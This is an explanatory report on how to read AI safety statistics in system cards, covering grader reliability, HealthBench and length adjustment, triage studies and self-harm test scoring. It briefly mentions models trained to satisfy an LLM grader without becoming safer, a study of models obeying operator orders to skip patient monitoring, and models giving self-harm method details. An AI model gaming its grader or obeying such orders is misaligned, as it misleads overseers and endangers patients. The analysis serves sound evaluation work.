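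This method can't solve the hate row, because the old model also failed some prompts and results could change in both directions. Suppose there were 104 prompts and failures rose from 10 to 18, which would reproduce both scores. If the new model failed eight prompts that the old one had passed, and passed none that the old one had failed, p would be 0.008 and the fall would have an asterisk. If it failed 12 and recovered four, p would be 0.077 and the fall would have no asterisk. The scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs *b* and *c* to tell them apart.

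The fall in the gore score is much harder to attribute to chance. The gore scores of all four models in the table are consistent with a set of 128 prompts, of which the old model would have failed 17 and the new model 38. On a set that size, the fall would be statistically significant even if the new model had passed all 17 prompts that the old model failed.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable" to its predecessor in every category without an asterisk. For extremism, that is too generous, because the missing asterisk means only that a test of 53 prompts could not rule out chance. The new model would have had to fail at least six of them, or more than 11%, to get an asterisk. If its true failure rate on prompts like these were 10%, the test would miss the change more than half the time.

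An asterisk marking a significant change can also mislead if a developer tests many categories. At a 10% threshold, about one comparison in ten will look significant when nothing has changed. OpenAI used that threshold when it forecast real-use violations for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. It found a significant rise in disallowed sexual content and a significant fall in disallowed mental-health responses. Williams and colleagues tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, and with that many, one of the two changes could easily be a false alarm.

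### Confidence intervals and perfect scores

A confidence interval is often more useful than an asterisk because it shows how imprecise a score is, giving a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If a tester repeated the test many times with fresh prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

For three failures in 53 prompts, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 16%. For 28 failures in 500, which is almost the same rate, it runs from about 4% to 8%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many prompts. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled, so the true rate can fall outside it if the prompt set is biased or the grader is bad. Even so, the interval is a useful check on a score reported to three decimal places when a single prompt changes it by about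 two percentage points. OpenAI reports 95% intervals for one of Astra's jailbreak tests.

It is a common mistake to conclude that two scores don't differ significantly because their confidence intervals overlap, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card contains an example. OpenAI tested whether its models responded with more harmful stereotypes when the user's name was typically male or typically female. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072, where lower is better. OpenAI concluded that the difference was not statistically meaningful because the confidence intervals overlapped.

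Overlapping confidence intervals are not enough to show that a difference is noise. If one model passes 360 of 400 prompts and another passes 340 of a separate 400, their 95% intervals run from about 87% to 93% and from about 81% to 89%. These overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. When both models answer the same prompts, as they usually do in a system card, a paired test is often more sensitive. OpenAI may still be right that the difference in its scores is noise, since it used more than 600 prompts and the scores are tiny.

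Perfect scores need a confidence interval most, because 1.000 looks like certainty. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes *n* independent prompts in a row is (1 − p)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance is 5%, which is about 3/*n*. After 100 passes in a row, the true rate could still be about 3%. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 passes in a row.

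If GPT-5.3 Instant's perfect score on extremism came from 53 prompts, the upper bound on its true failure rate would be about 5.5%, very close to the 5.7% observed for GPT-5.5 Instant. The two models could have the same true failure rate, with the older one scoring higher by chance.

Readers cannot apply the rule when the developer withholds *n*. GPT-5.3 Instant also scored 1.000 in OpenAI's simulated mental-health conversations, but the card does not give the number of conversations or messages. The number of messages alone would not be enough, because messages within a conversation are not independent. A thousand messages from 50 conversations provide less evidence about a model than a thousand messages from separate conversations.

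Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 responses from real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, and calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour could have escaped them only if it was rarer than about three in 100,000 responses. Because they disclosed the sample size and the assumption, readers can dispute the assumption and recalculate the bound.

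### When a language model is the grader

All of this arithmetic depends on the grader's verdicts being correct. The grader is usually another language model, because people would take too long to review hundreds of thousands of responses. Developers normally have people label a small sample, then check how often the grader's verdicts match the human labels.

Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is, because two graders who passed almost everything would agree most of the time without any skill. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

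In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people each labelled 30 responses. The model grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71 after correcting for the roughly 54% agreement expected by chance. Pairs of people who labelled the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, so the grader agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other.

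*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports an even better result. Its two model graders and three human annotators scored the severity of safety failures from 1 to 5. On final responses, a model and a person gave exactly the same score 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for two people. With only 80 samples, a gap of about two points could well be chance, but the model graders were clearly not much worse than the people.

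*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared model graders on six safety criteria instead of a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. The amount of disagreement between graders varied with the criterion and the type of harm. A good agreement rate for violence therefore does not show that the same grader is reliable on medical advice.

A grader can make the same mistake every time, so repeating the grading can't replace checking it against people's ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two graders that run on local computers against nine people, using 300 responses. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. When people agree that closely, a vague standard can't explain why a grader's ratings differ substantially from theirs. On subjects where people disagree, even a grader's perfect agreement with one reviewer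 would prove little.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label the responses of GPT-5-series models, so the grader may have missed errors that it shares with them. This can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two models each break the policy on 10% of prompts, and the grader misses 20% of the violations by another company's model but 40% of those by a model from its own family. The models would score 0.92 and 0.94, so the one from the grader's family would look safer.

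Comparisons between models in one family are less vulnerable to a grader's blind spots, because a shared blind spot raises every score by a similar amount. They can still mislead if training has taught the newer model to satisfy the grader without becoming safer. When OpenAI updated one of its tests of conflicting instructions, it improved the grading partly to make the grader harder to exploit.

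Checking a forecast against real use doesn't solve this problem if the same grader labels both. The forecasts of Williams and colleagues correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but GPT-5 Thinking labelled the data for both. If it never recognised a type of violation, that type would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the two would still agree. The researchers note that they had validated their graders earlier and that these may be imperfect.

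Rare failures are particularly hard to grade. Suppose 100,000 responses include ten real violations, and a grader catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless responses. It would flag about 19 responses, and about ten of those would be harmless, even though it graded 99.99% of all the responses correctly. On a hard set where 15% of responses are violations, almost none of the responses flagged by the same grader would be harmless.

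OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be less precise for rare behaviours. The overall agreement rate is therefore little help in judging a rate as low as its forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. An assessor should ask what share of the flagged responses human reviewers confirmed as violations, and how many violations the reviewers found in a sample of responses that the grader had passed.

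## Health information

OpenAI's main evidence on medical answers comes from HealthBench, a public test it introduced in 2025. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports four HealthBench scores for the same model, ranging from 36.6 to 95.5 out of 100. A supplier could make Astra look mediocre or nearly perfect by choosing which score to quote. Choosing the right one takes some knowledge of how the test works.

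### How HealthBench scores an answer

*HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) tests models on 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the replies, with a separate list for each conversation. A criterion describes something a reply should do, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, or should avoid, such as recommending a drug the user can't take. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

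The grader is a language model, which decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ all the positive points available

Harmful statements subtract points, so a single reply can score below zero. The overall score is the average across conversations, and system cards show it on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 58 means the model earned, on average, a net 58% of the available points, not that 58% of its answers were safe.

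Arora and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. By May 2026, OpenAI had switched to an updated implementation of the test and recomputed its older models' scores, which is another reason not to mix figures from different cards.

A reply can score well even if it misses an emergency. Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which calls for urgent medical attention. The list gives 10 points for telling the parent to get urgent care, 6 for asking about feeding and breathing, 5 for explaining how to take a temperature, 5 for listing warning signs and 4 for plain language. A reply that does everything except recommend urgent care gets 20 of the 30 points, or 67%. A reply that only says, in plain language, to take the baby to hospital immediately gets 14 points, or 47%, even though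 it is safer. Physicians can prevent this with a heavy penalty for missing the emergency, but the published average doesn't show how often a model failed on the most important criterion.

HealthBench also grades only the model's reply. The grader can check whether the model advised going to hospital, but not whether the parent understood or followed the advice. It also cannot check whether a real parent would have mentioned the baby's age, because the earlier messages are written in advance.

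### Which of the four scores to use

The four scores in the Astra card come from the full test and three variants.

| Version | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | All 5,000 conversations | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 conversations that models handled badly in 2025 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 34 criteria that several physicians agreed were important | 95.5 | 95.5 |
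| HealthBench Professional | Tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Consensus is saturated. The five models in the Astra card score between 95.1 and 95.6, and GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model from 2025, scores 95.2 in the May card. The missing points, roughly 4.5, could still matter because physicians agreed on the criteria. Missed emergency referrals would be much worse than unclear wording, so an assessor should ask for a breakdown of the misses.

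OpenAI believes the full HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the newest models. Near that ceiling, lost points come largely from doubtful criteria and grading errors, so a better answer may not earn a better score. The company recommends HealthBench Professional instead, saying that gains on it have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better. Outsiders can't check that claim without the internal results.

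The switch also changes whose questions the score represents, because HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' use of a model. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction knows which details to include and may notice a wrong answer, while a frightened patient may do neither. The 64.7 is the most relevant of the four scores for a hospital buying a tool for its staff. If a company is building a symptom checker for the public, the 58.3 better represents its users, even though OpenAI considers that test less informative.

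The size of a reported improvement also depends on the comparison model. In the May card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant improved on GPT-5.3 Instant by 5.5 points on HealthBench Professional. The same table lists scores of 37.6 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 35.7 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 32.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Most of the improvement therefore made up for earlier losses, and the new model is only 0.8 points above GPT-5.1 Instant. On HealthBench Hard, it scores 22.9, slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant's 23.3.

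### Correcting for answer length

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a developer could raise its HealthBench score by making the model wordier. OpenAI now reports a length-adjusted score to remove this advantage. Replies of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 to 350 English words, keep their score. For other lengths, the calculation is:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − penalty × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

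The penalty is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the full test, 3.92 on Hard and 0.20 on Consensus.

Astra's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over the limit. At 1.47 points per 500 extra characters, the deduction is 3.5 points, which lowers the score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 2,775 characters, so it loses 2.3 points and falls from 40.7 to 38.4. Its lead over GPT-5.3 Instant shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.5, so a fifth of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

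The adjustment doesn't change which model leads on HealthBench Professional, but it does on the full test.

| Model | Unadjusted | Mean characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

Astra ranks third before the adjustment for length, behind the cheaper Terra, and first after it. Terra's replies were 525 characters longer on average and scored 1.8 points more, so Astra comes out ahead of Terra if an extra 500 characters raises the score by more than about 1.7 points. OpenAI's estimate of 2.99 points is well above that, so the ranking is probably right, although the card gives no confidence interval for either the scores or the length penalty.

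OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. Another company's model might gain more or less from extra length, so the same penalty could be too large or too small for it. The straight line also can't hold for very short replies, because it would give an empty reply a bonus of nearly 16 points on HealthBench Hard. The average replies in these cards are all much longer than that, but a developer could gain from the bonus by training a model to be terse.

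### The September correction

All of Astra's HealthBench figures above are the corrected ones OpenAI published on September 22, 19 days after the card. Neither the note above the table nor the change log gives the old values or describes the misconfiguration, so readers can't tell whether the error raised or lowered Astra's scores.

OpenAI presumably noticed the problem itself, since it credits no outsider in the log. On the same day, it added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card, and it may have found the problem while testing those models. The company deserves some credit for dating the correction and putting a notice directly above the table, where someone looking up a score will see it.

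Outsiders had little chance of finding the error by reading. The length calculation can reveal a typing mistake, because the three published numbers have to be consistent, but not a faulty test run, because the score and the length would both come from that run and still agree. A result far from those of earlier models might have raised suspicion, but a shift of two or three points would have looked like an ordinary improvement or decline.

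Rerunning the test would have been a better check, and it was possible in principle because HealthBench is public. The tester would have needed access to Astra, the same version of the test and grader, and the same settings. The table doesn't state the reasoning setting, so even a careful tester who got a different score might have concluded that the settings differed, and the mistake would have stayed in the card.

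### The ChatGPT Health triage study

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature within ChatGPT. Within days, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai was testing how well it handled triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the work as the product's first independent safety evaluation.

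For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians used published guidelines to assign each case the correct level of urgency: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. For half of the 60 cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels.

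The team then wrote 16 versions of each case, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether there was a misleading remark, for example that a friend thought it was nothing serious. Among the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well on those of intermediate urgency and badly on the least and most urgent. It was right on 93% of the cases that could wait weeks, but it told 65% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it understated the urgency by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

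The emergencies in that figure came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies and give the counts for each in their supplement.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
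| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection combined | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Pooling all six conditions would give an under-triage rate of 17% instead of 52%. Neither rate applies to emergencies in general, because the researchers chose which conditions to include. Sixteen variants of one asthma case also provide much less evidence than 16 different emergencies would. The table supports the narrower finding that the product recognised dramatic emergencies but often missed the urgency of an illness that was still getting worse.

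The model's explanations fit that reading. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences. More data didn't help with these emergencies, but helped greatly with minor complaints. When patients who could safely stay at home gave only their symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent 95% of them to a doctor. Adding reassuring measurements reduced this to 34%. Most people at home have no such measurements, so unnecessary referrals may be more common in real use than the overall figure suggests.

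Misleading remarks from friends or family changed the recommendation mainly in borderline cases, where the advice shifted in 13% of responses with a remark and 3% without one. Nearly all of the shifted answers were still at a level the physicians accepted. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their confidence interval did not rule out an under-triage rate as much as 14 percentage points higher for Black patients. They also found that a banner offering crisis help appeared inconsistently, which is relevant to the tests on self-harm.

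Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded the underlying model as a "thinking" version of GPT-5 mini, a small model. Astra's HealthBench scores, published eight months later, therefore don't measure the performance of that model or the product built around it. Henman, an outside expert quoted by Medical Brief, complained that it was unclear how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT Health and which guardrails it had added.

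### Testing the same cases in other formats

The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a single letter and not to ask clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affected the result. It reran the basic version of each of the 60 cases, without misleading remarks or obstacles, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

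The team asked a language model to rewrite each case in a patient's words without changing the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had altered the content or the urgency. When a model answered in prose, two other language models converted the answer into a letter from A to D. The last column of the table covers the four cases behind the original emergency figure.

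| Question and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The share of missed emergencies with the patient's wording rises from about 21% to 50% when the models may answer freely. Every free answer that missed the emergency level was graded C. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they usually gave this advice a C. By a keyword count, 60% of the free answers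 made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

A physician who reviewed 23 of the answers rated 20 as clinically safe. This is reassuring, but it is one person's view of a small sample chosen to include difficult cases. The original team used asthma guidelines to decide that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, but the reviewer disagreed. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies in the original study. If the reviewer is right, only the ketoacidosis cases remain as emergencies, and the under-triage rate falls to 5 of 32, or 16%.

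Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that the emergency rate is a property of the measurement and not of the models, because each format produced a new answer. The difference may come partly from changes in the advice and partly from how the graders scored it, as they acknowledge elsewhere. The difference can also go in the opposite direction. In an asthma case the team wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

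The replication doesn't clear ChatGPT Health either, because the team couldn't test the product, which wasn't available in its region, and ran more capable models than GPT-5 mini. The team suggests comparing its 17% with the original responses to the same four basic cases, where ChatGPT Health missed one of four. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. Of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case, ChatGPT Health sent only the basic version to the emergency department and gave the other 15 a C.

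### How a good score and bad triage can both be true

In the triage study, ChatGPT Health had a respectable average despite an alarming failure on emergencies. About 81% of its 960 responses fell within the range the physicians accepted. Only 64 responses, or 7%, concerned clear emergencies, so the model could have missed all of them and still scored above 75%. HealthBench has the same weakness because it averages over thousands of conversations and over many criteria within each one. A model can earn most of the points for clarity, completeness and accuracy while getting the most important decision wrong.

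The two tests also differ in that a HealthBench reply can earn credit for asking a question or giving conditional advice, while the triage prompt allowed neither. An assessor who wants to know whether a model recognises emergencies should look for results on emergencies alone, with the number of separate conditions tested and whether the errors overstated or understated the urgency. An overall accuracy figure counts sending a healthy person to a clinic, which wastes time and money, the same as sending someone with failing lungs home for a day, which can kill them.

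Users add a further source of error. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, imagined being in it at home, and decided what to do and which conditions might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use, mostly an internet search.

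When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did no worse than these participants at choosing a course of action and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

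GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversation with a participant. In 16 of the 30 transcripts examined closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer, partly because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

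Standard tests didn't predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the corresponding scenario right. When a language model played the patients instead, the results were better but only weakly related to those of real people. Developers' own safety tests with simulated users may have the same weakness.

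All three models are now old, and the participants were not actually ill, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free answers asked the patient at least one direct question. But a higher HealthBench score doesn't show that this problem has gone away, because the test has no patient who can forget a symptom or ignore advice. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that performance in real triage should be the deciding test, and that human clinicians still have the advantage there.

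### What a safety reminder can change

A hospital that builds on a model writes its own instructions, and some may conflict with patients' interests. Another team at Mount Sinai tested how 20 models respond to such instructions, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. One instruction was to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions presented the request as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model then chose one of four actions, such as obeying, keeping to the recommended monitoring or asking a clinician for help.

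The researchers used 501 variations of 50 written scenarios, plus 100 cases adapted from hospital discharge summaries, and collected more than 10 million responses. Without a safety reminder, 16.6% of the choices were potentially harmful. A brief reminder cut the rate by about two-fifths, to 10.1%, and the rate fell in 19 of the 20 models.

As with OpenAI's hard prompts, these rates don't measure how often harm would occur in ordinary use, and they tell us little about how a chatbot would answer a patient's question about a rash. The study is most useful to businesses that use the API, because it shows that a sentence or two in the system prompt can change a model's medical choices. A HealthBench score obtained without the hospital's instructions therefore can't show how the model will behave with them.

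*Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. The researchers tested 16 models on it and found that instructions to behave safely brought only limited and inconsistent improvements. This result may differ from the Mount Sinai result because the two involve different kinds of failure. A safety reminder can help a model decide between an order and a patient's safety when it already detects the danger, but it may do much less when the model doesn't detect its own mistake.

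One MedGuard test changed only a patient's race and checked whether the model's predicted risk of death or cost of care stayed the same. The average score was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. All the models scored higher on ordinary medical knowledge than on the safety measures, so a developer that reports only knowledge scores would miss the weaknesses that MedGuard found.

### Comparing one company's answers with another's

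The harmful-request and over-refusal rates in Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 can't be compared with OpenAI's HealthBench scores. If someone asks for the dose of a common painkiller and Claude gives the wrong one, neither rate would count the error. Google's statement that Gemini 4 Argon met its launch thresholds gives a buyer even less information about how accurate its medical answers are.

Independent tests that ask several models the same questions are a better basis for comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded study of respiratory questions, collected 150 responses each from ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1. ChatGPT gave an acceptable triage recommendation in 88.7% of its responses, Gemini in 82.0% and Grok in 75.3%. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT under-triaged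 four, Gemini eight and Grok eleven.

The difference between four and eleven is large enough to take seriously, but it applies only to these versions and this subject. Flash is also Google's lighter line of models, so the result doesn't rank the three companies. ChatGPT's 8% is far below the 52% from the ChatGPT Health study, although both studies included breathing problems. The model, the cases and the scoring all differed, so the two percentages don't show how much the product improved.

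Questions that ask only for information seem to be easier. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* found no factual errors in 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Of the 24 answers from each of the other models, one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one from Grok 4.3 and nine from DeepSeek-V3.2 had errors. The clinicians who rated the answers judged every safety risk they found to be low. With only 24 answers, a model that made no errors could still have a true error rate of about 12%. Explaining pancreatitis also demands less of a model than deciding whether a user has it and needs to go to the hospital right away.

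## Distress and self-harm

In system cards, developers score conversations about suicide, self-harm and severe distress differently from ordinary medical questions. HealthBench gives a reply points for what it does well, but for these conversations developers mostly list what a model should avoid, such as describing a method of self-harm or encouraging a delusion, and count how often the model avoids it.

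### Why the scores measure compliance

Anthropic says conversations about distress and self-harm are hard to assess because users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear. Graders can apply a rule about what to avoid more consistently than they can judge what would have helped most.

The rules still involve choices that clinicians dispute. Chatbots sometimes suggest an uncomfortable physical sensation as a substitute for self-harm. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes such techniques as clinically contested and notes that research has not shown them to reduce the urge. Its reviewers therefore treat the suggestion as a fault, but a clinician who recommends the technique might not.

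A reply can also follow every rule but do little to help the user. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that 99.28% of the model's replies to risky messages were harmless in single-turn tests on the API. Its reviewers also found faults that this rate does not measure. The model's replies tended to be long and circuitous, which could overwhelm someone who was struggling, and they sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help.

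### Why single replies are a weak test

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. In some of Anthropic's test conversations, for example, the user mentions having been laid off. Later messages don't refer to the layoff, but answers to them could include information relevant to a suicide method. A grader who saw only the last question would probably pass a factual answer and might count a refusal as over-refusal.

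Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm show that the single-reply test reveals little. The results come from the June 2026 Sonnet 5 card and are for the API without a system prompt.

| Model | Harmless single replies | Conversations handled appropriately throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (±9) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.60% | 70% (±13) |
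| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (±10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) |

The six models score within a point of one another on single replies, but their scores on longer conversations span 20 points. Mythos 5 has the highest score on one measure and the lowest on the other. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order may be partly due to chance, but every model failed at least a quarter of the longer conversations, which a reader would not guess from the single-reply scores alone.

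### How the simulated conversations work

In OpenAI's older tests of longer conversations, the model read a fixed dialogue and wrote the next reply, which a grader then checked. In the newer "dynamic" tests, a simulated user reacts to what the model has just written. This user tries to draw out a bad response, but OpenAI also wants it to be realistic. If the model deflects a question, the user can rephrase it or return to it later.

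The grader then checks every message the model sent, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reports separate scores for self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and "mental health", which covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

Anthropic's policy experts first write a specification that describes a persona, what that person wants and the tactics they will use. A Claude model then writes the user messages as that person, and the model under test replies. A grader compares the whole conversation with a rubric for that type of risk. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single bad reply can make the whole conversation a failure.

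The model that plays the user affects how hard the test is. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 as both simulated user and grader. The new user made more sophisticated and persuasive attempts to escalate, and the new grader was slightly stricter. A model could therefore score lower than before without being less safe.

Scores can also change when the same model simulates the user. Mythos Preview scored 54% (±14) in the Opus 4.8 card and 70% (±13) in the later Sonnet 5 card, although Opus 4.6 played the user both times. Routine changes to the test may explain part of the 16-point difference, and chance could explain the rest.

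As Bean and colleagues found with simulated patients, a language model is also a poor substitute for a real person. Someone in distress may write only a few words, change the subject or leave. A language model told to pursue an objective will probably be more persistent and articulate, which could make the test harder than real use in some ways and easier in others.

### The same behaviour under two scoring units

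OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, and this choice can change a score a lot. Suppose a model sends ten messages in each of 100 conversations. It makes no mistakes in 63 conversations and at least one in each of the other 37. Anthropic's method gives it 63%. OpenAI's method gives it 96.3% if each failed conversation contains only one bad message, and 63% if all ten are bad.

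| Bad messages in each failed conversation | Total bad messages | Share of good messages | Share of good conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 96.3% | 63% |
| 3 | 111 | 88.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 370 | 63.0% | 63% |

A per-message score also leaves the share of conversations without violations uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.901 for simulated self-harm conversations, so about 99 messages in 1,000 broke its policy. If each conversation had ten messages, those 99 could be spread across 99 of the 100 conversations, leaving 1% free of violations, or concentrated in ten, leaving 90% free. If each message had the same independent chance of failing, about 35% of conversations (0.901 to the tenth power) would be free of violations.

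Sonnet 5's 63% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% therefore don't show which model is safer. The difference in scoring units alone rules out the comparison, and the prompts, policies and graders also differ.

Longer conversations also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets 95.5% of its messages right, with independent errors, will get through about 63% of ten-message conversations without a mistake, but only about 40% of twenty-message ones. Harmless small talk, by contrast, raises OpenAI's score. If half of a model's messages come before any sign of risk, it can fail a fifth of the rest and still score 90%.

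When someone is in crisis, scoring the whole conversation is usually more useful than scoring each message, because a single message with dangerous details can cause harm. But Anthropic's score can also count a minor lapse, such as an unwanted guess at a diagnosis, the same as a description of a method of self-harm. An assessor should ask for both scores from the same transcripts, along with how severe the failures were and where each conversation first went wrong.

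### What went wrong with Sonnet 5

Sonnet 5 responded appropriately throughout 63% (±10) of the self-harm conversations on the API and 90% (±6) on claude.ai. The rate was higher there because of the system prompt. If the margins are 95% intervals, they are consistent with about 100 conversations on each surface, and a 27-point gap would be far too large to be chance.

Sonnet 4.6 had scored 74% on the API. Anthropic correctly describes the fall to 63% as not statistically significant, because with about 100 conversations per model, two equally safe models would differ by that much almost one time in ten. The fall is still worth taking seriously, because Anthropic's reviewers also noticed a specific problem when they read the transcripts.

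In conversations that began with the user disclosing a source of distress, such as a lost job, Sonnet 5 recognised the risky context about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did. But it acted on this less consistently and more often gave details relevant to a method of self-harm in a later reply. A test that only measured whether the model noticed the user's distress would have missed this difference. The claude.ai system prompt reduces the problem, but Anthropic still lists it as something to improve in the model itself.

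The reviewers also found improvements in Sonnet 5, which offered crisis resources sooner and was less likely to present itself as an alternative to a crisis line or promise to always be there. But it became more likely to introduce a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user had never mentioned. The system prompt did less to correct this than it had for Fable 5.

Sonnet 5 scored 90% on claude.ai, so about one in ten of these difficult conversations still went wrong, although the test left out the banner that shows crisis resources to real users.

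A month later, Claude Opus 5 scored 69% (±9) on the API and 90% (±9) on claude.ai. Anthropic's later summary for Claude Opus 5.5 described its mental-health results only as comparable to these Opus 5 results.

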